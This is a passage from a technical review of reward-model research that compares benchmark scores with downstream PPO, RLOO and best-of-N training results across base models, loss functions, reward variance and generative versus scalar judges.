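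Jin and colleagues then looked at how six benchmark scores vary together among models fine-tuned from the same base. The patterns were nearly the same for five of the eight most common bases, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but clearly different for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. When they hid some scores of models based on Qwen 2.5 14B, they reconstructed the missing scores more accurately from other models with the same base than from the whole leaderboard.

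The causal analysis separated the scores of each base model's descendants into independent sources of variation, then searched for one set of underlying abilities that fitted all the base models. The result is a causal chain from general ability through instruction following to advanced maths. This analysis holds the base model fixed, but it estimates how abilities affect each other, not what a particular loss function or data set adds.

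The result also depends on which bases are included. The chain covers four bases. Jin and colleagues dropped a fifth, Qwen 2 7B, because the shared model fitted better without it. When they added Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, the general ability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. The link from instruction following to maths was more stable.

They tested that link by fine-tuning four models on about 500 examples from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The gains below are in percentage points.

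| Base | Gain on IFEval | Gain on hard maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47 | −1 |

The IFEval gains are unsurprising because the models were trained on the benchmark's own examples. The maths scores rose only on the two Qwen models, so the experiment supports the link for Qwen but barely for the other bases. Averaged over the four bases, the maths gain would be about two points, which describes none of them well. Jin and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of fine-tuning separately for each base and leave matching and stratification of leaderboard entries to future work.

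## Does a better benchmark score make a reward model better for training?

Every comparison so far has used a benchmark score as the outcome. Most developers want a reward model to improve a policy's responses, so a design that raises the score is useful to them only if those responses improve too. Malik and colleagues tested this for both best-of-N sampling and PPO, using Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy.

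### Picking the best of 16 responses

For the sampling test, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests of maths, code, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation of 0.87 is between a reward model's overall RewardBench 2 score and the average result of its selected responses on the seven tests. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality predicted the results best. Focus and ties predicted them less well, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

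Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak policy on purpose. When they tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct instead, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy that is often wrong, and a higher benchmark score would probably bring less benefit with a stronger policy.

### Seventeen PPO runs

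Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models and measured the resulting policies on nine tasks, keeping the best checkpoint for each reward model. The policy started at 54.1. For comparison, Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the Tulu pairs directly without a reward model, scores 60.3. These are ten of the 17 reward models:

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
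|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
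| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their values are comparable only within a column.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The largest gain, 6.6 points, came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Llama Instruct trained on the Tulu pairs did no better as a PPO reward than a model trained on the same pairs with flipped labels.

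### Why the correlation changes sign

The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends heavily on which of the 17 reward models it includes. The figures below are a new calculation from Malik and colleagues' table.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO result | Correlation with best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 | +0.92 |
| All but the lowest scorer | 16 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
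| All but the three with flipped labels | 14 | −0.72 | +0.66 |
| Tulu base, with the Tulu pairs in the training data | 9 | −0.26 | +0.72 |

The +0.72 comes mostly from one reward model, which scored 6.1 and supplies 86% of the covariance. It ranks responses almost backwards, and PPO with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0. The benchmark is clearly good at detecting a broken reward model, but few developers need a benchmark to detect one.

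About four fifths of the negative covariance behind the −0.72 comes from the difference between two groups among the remaining 14 models. Nine have a Tulu base and were trained on the Tulu pairs. They average 60.6 on the benchmark and 60.1 after PPO. The other five have a different base or were trained only on Skywork's pairs, and they average 69.3 on the benchmark but only 56.4 after PPO. Llama Instruct raises a reward model's benchmark score and apparently also makes it less suitable for training Tulu, so the base model confounds the relationship between score and usefulness. The high score itself doesn't harm the policy. Pooling the groups hides this, much as in Simpson's paradox, although here the correlation is also negative within each group.

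The nine matched models span 19 points on the benchmark, but their PPO results range only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the higher-scoring models did not train measurably better policies. Chance alone could produce that whole PPO range, since two pairs of reward models in the full table have identical listed settings and still differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points in their PPO results. The correlation of −0.26 between benchmark score and PPO result has a 95% interval of −0.79 to 0.49. For the same nine models, the benchmark score still predicted best-of-16 results well.

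Other benchmarks have the same problem. On the first RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models scored higher than all nine matched ones but trained worse policies.

### Two kinds of mismatch

Malik and colleagues treat the five mismatched models as one group, but they differ from the matched models in two ways. Three have a Llama Instruct base. The other two have a Tulu base but trained only on Skywork's pairs, while the prompts for PPO came from the Tulu collection. Some of the runs share a learning rate of 0.000003 and one pass over the data, which allows closer comparisons:

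| Change | PPO result before the change | PPO result after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base from Tulu SFT to Llama Instruct, both data sources | 60.4 | 55.2 (mean of two) | 5.2 |
| Base from Tulu SFT to Llama Instruct, Tulu pairs | 59.9 (mean of two) | 56.4 | 3.5 |
| Data from Tulu to Skywork pairs, Tulu SFT base | 59.9 (mean of two) | 58.5 | 1.4 |

The two repeated pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs. The losses from changing the base are several times larger. The loss from changing the data could be due to chance, though a second Skywork-only model, trained for two epochs, scored even lower, at 57.0.

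Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the prompts. But Skywork's pairs also differ from the Tulu collection in their responses and labels, and there are fewer of them. The Tulu collection includes responses that Tulu SFT wrote itself, so a reward model trained only on Skywork's pairs gets less training on the policy's own writing, which could matter as much as the prompts.

Malik and colleagues call the larger loss a lineage effect, and they recommend starting the reward model from the same lineage as the policy. The two can start from different checkpoints, since reward models built on Tulu RL trained the Tulu SFT policy about as well as those built on Tulu SFT.

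However, this is not evidence about model families, because the loss appeared between two post-training lines, Llama Instruct and Tulu, that have the same pretrained ancestor. Using a reward model with a different tokenizer in PPO is complicated, so Malik and colleagues tested no Qwen or Gemma reward models this way.

They also trained only one policy, so these runs can't show whether Llama Instruct reward models suit Tulu badly or are poor rewards for PPO in general. Using the same reward models to train Llama Instruct would help.

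In best-of-16 sampling, the three Llama Instruct reward models had the three best results of all 17 when choosing among Tulu SFT's responses, so they can rank those responses well. PPO must be failing because of something that best-of-16 sampling doesn't use. This could be the size of the gaps between scores, or how the reward model scores new kinds of responses that the policy learns to write during training.

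### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, concentrate on the size of the gaps. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a given policy writes to a given prompt. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses:

variance = ½ · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

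Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt x. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different variances.

A policy with just two possible responses shows why this matters. Suppose it writes the better one with probability p, and the reward model scores that one higher by d. The policy controls p through a number z, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the average reward with respect to z is

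p(1 − p) · d

and the reward variance is p(1 − p) · d². With p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, while a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both reward models rank the responses perfectly, but the second gives the policy a hundredth of the push.

The slope depends on the policy as much as on the gap. If the policy produces the better response only once in a thousand tries, the slope falls to about 0.001 even with a gap of 1. The same reward model can therefore have high variance on one policy and low variance on another.

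Razin and colleagues prove a general version for policies that write text token by token. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score. A high variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee progress.

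Two further theorems cover a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each response. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score a very good response much higher than all others. The second shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. In the proof, each reward model rewards a different good response, so each works for policies that already produce that response fairly often.

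Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model is more likely to push the policy towards responses that score well without being good. They also note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which fits the contrast in Malik and colleagues' results.

### Experiments on variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute, so they used ArmoRM in place of human judgement. Their policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, fine-tuned on example answers. They trained five reward models from it on preference pairs that ArmoRM had labelled. Some pairs contained the policy's own responses and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with the policy's share ranging from 0 to 100% across the five models.

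They also made an artificial reward model by taking ArmoRM and shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts. This left every ranking intact but reduced the variance. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
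| Trained on 50% own responses | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on 0% own responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Training with the shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the trained reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training with ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall.

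After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, and the 95% interval for the 0.83 correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.98. In four variations with the smaller Pythia 1B, the correlation with variance was between 0.26 and 0.41.

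Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses are also confounded across the five trained reward models. The two rise together with a correlation above 0.99, so the results can't show which of them helped. Only the artificial model separates them. It shows that engineered low variance can slow training, but not how often low variance does so in ordinary reward models.

Razin and colleagues then used four public reward models to train several policies. The table gives the gain in ArmoRM's score, in standard deviations of ArmoRM's scores on the untrained policy's responses. Each reward model's score on the first RewardBench is in brackets after its name.

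| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
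| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Three different reward models each gave the largest gain on at least one policy, which supports the claim that the best choice depends on the policy. But variance is a poor predictor of that choice here, since RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on all six policies and never gave the largest gain. It was also the least accurate on every policy's own responses, so the policies learned to score higher on it without improving as much as measured by ArmoRM.

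The two GRM models come from the same developers, so comparing them gives a rough check for a family advantage. The Llama version leads the Gemma version by an average of 0.011 on the four Llama policies, and they are level on average on the Pythia policies. That is at most a slight advantage, about the size of the variation between runs.

### When a wrong score helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add another reason why accuracy predicts training results poorly. Some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm, and some speed up learning. In their simplest setting, with one prompt and unrelated responses, the push that training gives to a response is

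probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response, and once it produces little else, it has almost no chance of sampling anything better.

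If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average drops to −0.98, the best response gets a push of about 0.020, and the mediocre one gets a slightly negative push. Training now moves the policy directly toward the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. An accuracy benchmark that compared the mediocre response with a bad one would count this helpful score as an error if the bad one scored higher.

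They used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure. The adjusted version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average, because training will push the policy away from them anyway. To test it, they used 13 public reward models to train each of four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with ArmoRM again as the judge. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than plain accuracy, but its correlations stayed below 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, with ArmoRM's labels replacing the benchmark's own, correlated negatively with the gains.

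The Llama Instruct reward model that Malik and colleagues released was the most accurate of the 13 on the RewardBench 2 prompts, yet it ranked tenth or lower on every policy. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate on those prompts, but it came second or third on the two Llama policies and on OLMo. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward produced the largest gain on OLMo but made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy much worse.

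### A test across families

In Shang and colleagues' experiments, RLOO worked with reward models from a different family than the policy, so their results also allow a test of whether a shared family helps, which Malik and colleagues couldn't run. Two of the 13 reward models use Skywork's V2 recipe and have 8 billion parameters, one with a Llama base and one with a Qwen base. If a shared family helps, the Qwen-based reward model's lead over the Llama-based one should be larger on the Qwen policy than on the Llama policies.

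| Policy | Gain with Llama 3.1 8B reward model | Gain with Qwen3-8B reward model | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.362 | 0.389 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.238 | 0.281 | 0.043 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 2.179 | 2.214 | 0.035 |

The Qwen reward model's lead on the Qwen policy falls between its leads on the two Llama policies, and as a share of the total gain, its lead is smallest on the Qwen policy. This comparison shows no sign that a reward model works better for policies from its own family. The Qwen version is the better reward model for all four policies, although its official RewardBench 2 score is 5.7 points lower.

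This doesn't refute Malik and colleagues' lineage effect, because the reward models and policies here share at most a model family, not a recent checkpoint. The outcomes also differ, since this study used ArmoRM's ratings and theirs used performance on nine tasks. The closest match among the 13 reward models is GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by far its largest gain. But it also ranked first for the smaller Llama and for Qwen, so it may simply be a good reward model.

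### Benchmarks that fit the use

To predict training results better, a benchmark may need to resemble the training task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes training Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models built on various bases. A multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. A benchmark that ignores the policy would probably not predict results this well if the lineage effect were always as strong as in Malik and colleagues' runs.

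For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between verdict accuracy on one benchmark and training results. For a score that also covers the written reasons, the correlation was 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a high correlation hard to find, as with the nine matched models. In both papers, the measure that predicted well was the one the paper proposed, so other teams should test these measures on new reward models.

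Even when reward models share a recipe, preference tests can miss a difference that matters in training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that its reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but training with the larger one produced clearly better policies.

### Telling lineage from variance

Low reward variance might cause the lineage effect. A Llama Instruct reward model may rank Tulu's responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores, which would explain both its good best-of-16 results and its weak PPO results. Malik and colleagues' table doesn't include reward variances, but measuring them would take little compute because it requires no PPO. Razin and colleagues measured variance using ten responses to each of 500 prompts. If the Llama Instruct models' scores for Tulu's responses vary as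 much as the Tulu-based models' scores do, after scaling, low variance can't explain the effect.

Training curves would also help distinguish these explanations. With low variance, the reward model's score and the policy's real performance should both rise slowly. If the policy is instead learning to write responses that the reward model overrates, the score should climb quickly while performance stalls or falls. Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint for each reward model, but the one trained with the highest-scoring Llama Instruct reward model was barely better than the starting policy. This fits slow learning slightly better, because policies often improve before they learn to write overrated responses. They also tried a weaker KL penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, and the gap remained.

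A firmer answer would require training both Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct with each of two reward models, one built on Tulu SFT and one on Llama Instruct, using the same preference data. If lineage matters, each policy should do better with the reward model built on it. If Llama Instruct reward models are simply bad for PPO, both policies should do better with the Tulu-based one. If each mismatch lowers the score by about four points, the two differences would add up to about eight points, with a standard error of only about 1.5 from a single run per combination.

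The same experiment could also test whether variance explains the advantage of a shared lineage. The score gaps of the matched reward models would be shrunk, without changing any rankings, until their variance equals that of the mismatched ones. If the advantage disappears, variance probably explains it. If it remains, it must come from something else the reward model inherits from its base. Multiplying the mismatched models' scores by a constant would be a worse test, because it also amplifies the noise in the training signal. Razin and colleagues tried such rescaling in preliminary runs, and it didn't change their results.

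## Do claims about loss functions and written reasoning survive matched comparisons?

A few teams have trained reward models from the same base model to compare loss functions, or to compare scalar and generative designs. In their results, some commonly claimed differences shrink or reverse.

### Bradley–Terry against regression

Public datasets used to offer either ratings, for regression, or choices between two responses, for Bradley–Terry training. Developers can turn ratings into choices by preferring the higher-rated response, but Nvidia's researchers got comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models that way. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, they collected both ratings and choices for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). Every reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B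 Instruct, and the team searched for a suitable learning rate for each.

Two variants of the Bradley–Terry loss use the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 to 3. If d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)) and the variants are

margin: ln(1 + e^(m − d))

scaled: m · ln(1 + e^(−d))

The margin loss trains the model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong. The scaled loss gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one.

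| Training | What the labels reveal | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | quality of each response | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | quality of each response | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, standard | which response is better | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | which is better, and by how much | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | which is better, and by how much | 92.7 |
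| Scaled Bradley–Terry, started from the helpfulness model | all of the above | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness beats standard Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points, but it also learns from richer labels, since two ratings show how far apart the responses are. Scaling the Bradley–Terry loss by preference strength cuts the lead to 0.3 points, which is effectively a tie because a single RewardBench score has a standard error of about half a point. Most of the apparent advantage of regression seems to come from the labels. The loss function still matters, because using preference strength as a margin instead gave no improvement over standard Bradley–Terry.

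The 93.7 in the last row isn't evidence for either loss, because that model was trained in two stages and on both kinds of labels. The team then moved its weights further in the direction they had changed during the second stage. The best of the 28 step sizes they tried scored 94.1, the top score on the leaderboard at the time, but trying that many could produce a 0.4-point gain by luck.

The near tie applies to one large Llama model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 smaller bases on HelpSteer2 and found that regression led by an average of 13 points. The simplest explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter chat model needs little training to become a good reward model, while a small one learns poorly from a few thousand preference labels. If so, the choice of loss matters mainly when the base is weak and the data are scarce.

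### Yes or no on a stated principle

*RLBFF* describes another alternative to Bradley–Terry. The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle such as clarity or accuracy, and predicts whether the response satisfies the principle. The score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", so the model needs no added layer and outputs only one token. For training data, the Nvidia team used a language model to extract principles from annotators' written feedback, and kept about 33,000 that all the annotators of a response had mentioned in some form. They compared the resulting model with a Bradley–Terry model trained from the same base on the same prompts and responses.

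| Base | Test | Bradley–Terry | Yes/no on a principle | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | RM-Bench | 71.4 | 72.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | JudgeBench | 62.9 | 64.0 | 1.1 |

Both tests mostly measure whether a reward model can recognise a correct response. The large model gains several times as much as the small one, so a developer who tried the method only at 8 billion parameters might reasonably have dropped it.

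Part of the gain comes from extra information at test time. The yes/no model gets a principle for each part of a test, such as "correctness of answer" for maths, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't. When the team gave the 70B model the same principle for every item, its lead fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only a few hundred items, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. The principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which is a poor description of them. The team may have picked it because it scored well.

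### Do generative models gain more from size?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that generative reward models scale more effectively with size than scalar ones. Their own generative models, RM-NLHF, earn an extra reward during reinforcement learning if the critique behind a correct verdict makes the same main points as a human's. They base the claim on a comparison of these models and two other generative systems with four public scalar models on seven preference tests.

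| Model | Output | Base | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | scalar | Llama 3 8B | 569,000 rated samples | 65.7 |
| URM | scalar | Llama 3.1 8B, by way of Skywork's reward model | Skywork's 80,000 pairs, then attribute ratings | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | scalar | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork's 80,000 pairs | 68.7 |
| INF-ORM | scalar | Llama 3.1 70B | a version of the same 80,000 pairs | 71.8 |
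| RM-R1 | generative | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | its developers' own mix | 57.6 and 70.4 |
| RRM | generative | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | its developers' own mix | 58.9 and 70.1 |
| RM-NLHF | generative | R1-distilled Qwen, 7B and 32B | 164,000 pairs, 36,000 of them with human critiques | 63.4 and 73.0 |

The R1-distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8 for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but its seven scores average 63.4.

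The generative systems gain between 9.5 and 12.8 points from 7 to 32 billion parameters, while the best scalar model gains 3.2 points from 8 to 70 billion. But every scalar model in the table has a Llama base and every trained generative model has a Qwen base, so no statistical adjustment of these rows can separate the effect of output form from the effect of model family.

The Qwen bases also improve with size before any reward training. As prompted judges, they score 52.1 at 7 billion parameters and 66.7 at 32 billion, a gain of 14.6 points. All three trained systems gain less between the two sizes, so reward training narrowed the gap. The small base is also at a disadvantage because three of the seven tests are about writing, and DeepSeek made it from a Qwen model specialised in maths but made the 32B base from a general model.

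An ablation in the same paper shows how much the base model family could matter. With one generative recipe, R1-distilled Llama 8B scored 63.6 and R1-distilled Qwen 7B scored 55.5. If that eight-point gap also held in the main comparison, RM-NLHF's 9.5-point gain from size would shrink to about 1.5 points when the Llama model replaced the small Qwen one.

The large RM-NLHF model beats the 70B scalar model by 1.1 points, but it trained on data from the same collections as two of the seven tests, HelpSteer3 and LitBench. On the other five, its lead is 0.4 points.

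### One base, two output forms

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained scalar and generative models on the same 400,000 preference pairs and the same two Llama bases. Their basic generative model writes no reasoning. It reads the prompt with both responses and answers A or B. If the network assigns the values Z_A and Z_B to the two labels before converting them to probabilities, then

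P(A) = e^(Z_A) / (e^(Z_A) + e^(Z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(Z_B − Z_A))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with Z_A and Z_B in place of the two scores, so the two forms have nearly the same loss. The main difference is that the generative model processes the two responses together and keeps the base model's original output layer.

| Base | Output | Held-out pairs from the training collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
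|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |

The scalar models score 2.5 to 3 points higher on familiar data, while the generative models score about six points higher on RewardBench, which tests unfamiliar data. The team suspects that the scalar models overfit. In support of this, adding an ordinary text-prediction loss raised the 8B scalar model's RewardBench score to 77.4, closing more than half of the gap. But it lowered the 3B model's score to 71.2, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

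These results also test the claim about size with matched models. Moving from the 3B to the 8B base adds 1.3 points to the scalar model's RewardBench score and 1.2 to the generative model's. On HHH-Alignment, a small test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, only the generative model improves. The range of sizes is narrow, but within one family there is little sign that generative models benefit much more from size than scalar models do.

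The full GRAM system scores 85.1 on RewardBench with the 8B base, 11.0 points above the scalar model. The output form accounts for 5.9 of those points. The rest come from an extra training stage, in which the model learns to write pairs of responses from data without preference labels, and from softened labels in the second stage.

The order reverses with a larger base model and less data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* includes a judge that also answers only with the better response, trained from the same 70B Llama model as the paper's scalar reward models. The judge scores 90.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for the standard Bradley–Terry model. These models learned from fewer than 7,000 carefully filtered pairs, so either the size of the base or the data could explain the reversal. Training the judge to write out the annotators' reasons before its verdict lowered its score further, to 88.1.

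### Generative judges as rewards

A judge that ranks well may still be a poor reward for training, as the PPO results with Llama Instruct reward models showed. *RRC* tests this for scalar and generative reward models. It trains one of each from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and another pair from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on about 40,000 preferences from HelpSteer3. The 3B generative model ranked responses clearly better than the 3B scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This comparison doesn't isolate output form, because the generative model was also trained on the annotators' written reasons, while the scalar model was trained only on the labels.

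They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The generative model's reward was the probability it gave to the verdict that a response was better than a reference response. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat. Before training, the policy's win rate was 27.4.

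| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, wins over the policy's other responses | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Generative, wins over a fixed set of responses | 35.8 | 39.4 |

When probabilities are used as rewards, the generative models' average gain over the scalar ones is 1.0 point for the 3B reward model and zero for the 8B one, across all five tests and policies that do and don't reason before answering. One likely reason is that a judge's verdict is usually settled by the end of its reasoning. In a related model that judged single responses, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, which leaves little room to distinguish between two good responses.

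Counting wins works much better. The extra compute doesn't explain this, because the probability method reached at most 32.8 with the 3B model when given the same number of judgements. But a scalar model can also count wins, without extra compute, by checking how many of the policy's other responses score lower. The experiment didn't include a policy trained that way, so the six-point lead over scalar scores could come from the counting as much as from the generative model.

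*RLBFF* compares a generative reward model built on Qwen3-32B with a Bradley–Terry model built on Llama 3.3 70B. When each was used as the reward for training Qwen3-32B, the trained policy scored 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user questions, with the generative model and 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. Because only the generative model shared its base with the policy, this comparison can't separate the effect of the shared base from the benefit of reasoning.

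### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Raychev and colleagues built everything from Qwen 3, so model family did not differ. They used pairs of short stories to compare generative judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set. They then trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. A separate 32B model rated the results. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating.

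The advantage averaged 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The reasoning judges' policies also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. Even among reasoning judges, greater accuracy didn't guarantee a better policy. A 4B judge from partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

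The verdict-only judges learned from labelled examples and the reasoning judges through reinforcement learning, so the two kinds differ in more than the reasoning. The training method has a large effect here. A 4B reasoning judge reached 64.7% on the fixed test when trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% when trained by reinforcement learning.

The 32B rater is another concern, because it is a verdict-only Qwen 3 model and supplied the labels for all the judges. When the team had a different Qwen model compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases. The Elo gaps in those settings, 135 and 269 points, would imply about 60 wins. Part of the verdict-only advantage probably reflects the original rater's preferences.

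### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

For problems that take several steps, a reward model can judge the solution as a whole (an outcome model) or judge every step and combine the results (a process model). Process models have a good reputation, mostly from work on maths. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained all four combinations of this choice and output form on each base model, then used each one to pick the best of several solutions.

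In maths, with R1-distilled Qwen bases of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, as expected. Both generative models beat the scalar ones, with the outcome version slightly ahead. The ranking was different on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, including law and chemistry. The generative outcome model was best, the two scalar models were about equal, and the generative process model was worst. This ranking held on R1-distilled Qwen 14B, R1-distilled Llama 8B and Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't depend on a single family.

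One reason is the length of the solutions. The scalar process model scores a solution by its worst step. If it wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps, independently, it would accept a sound five-step solution 90% of the time but a sound fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error has a fixed limit. Process models also tend to reject solutions that contain a mistake and then correct it. In the maths benchmark, 15% of the solutions had a wrong step but a right final answer.

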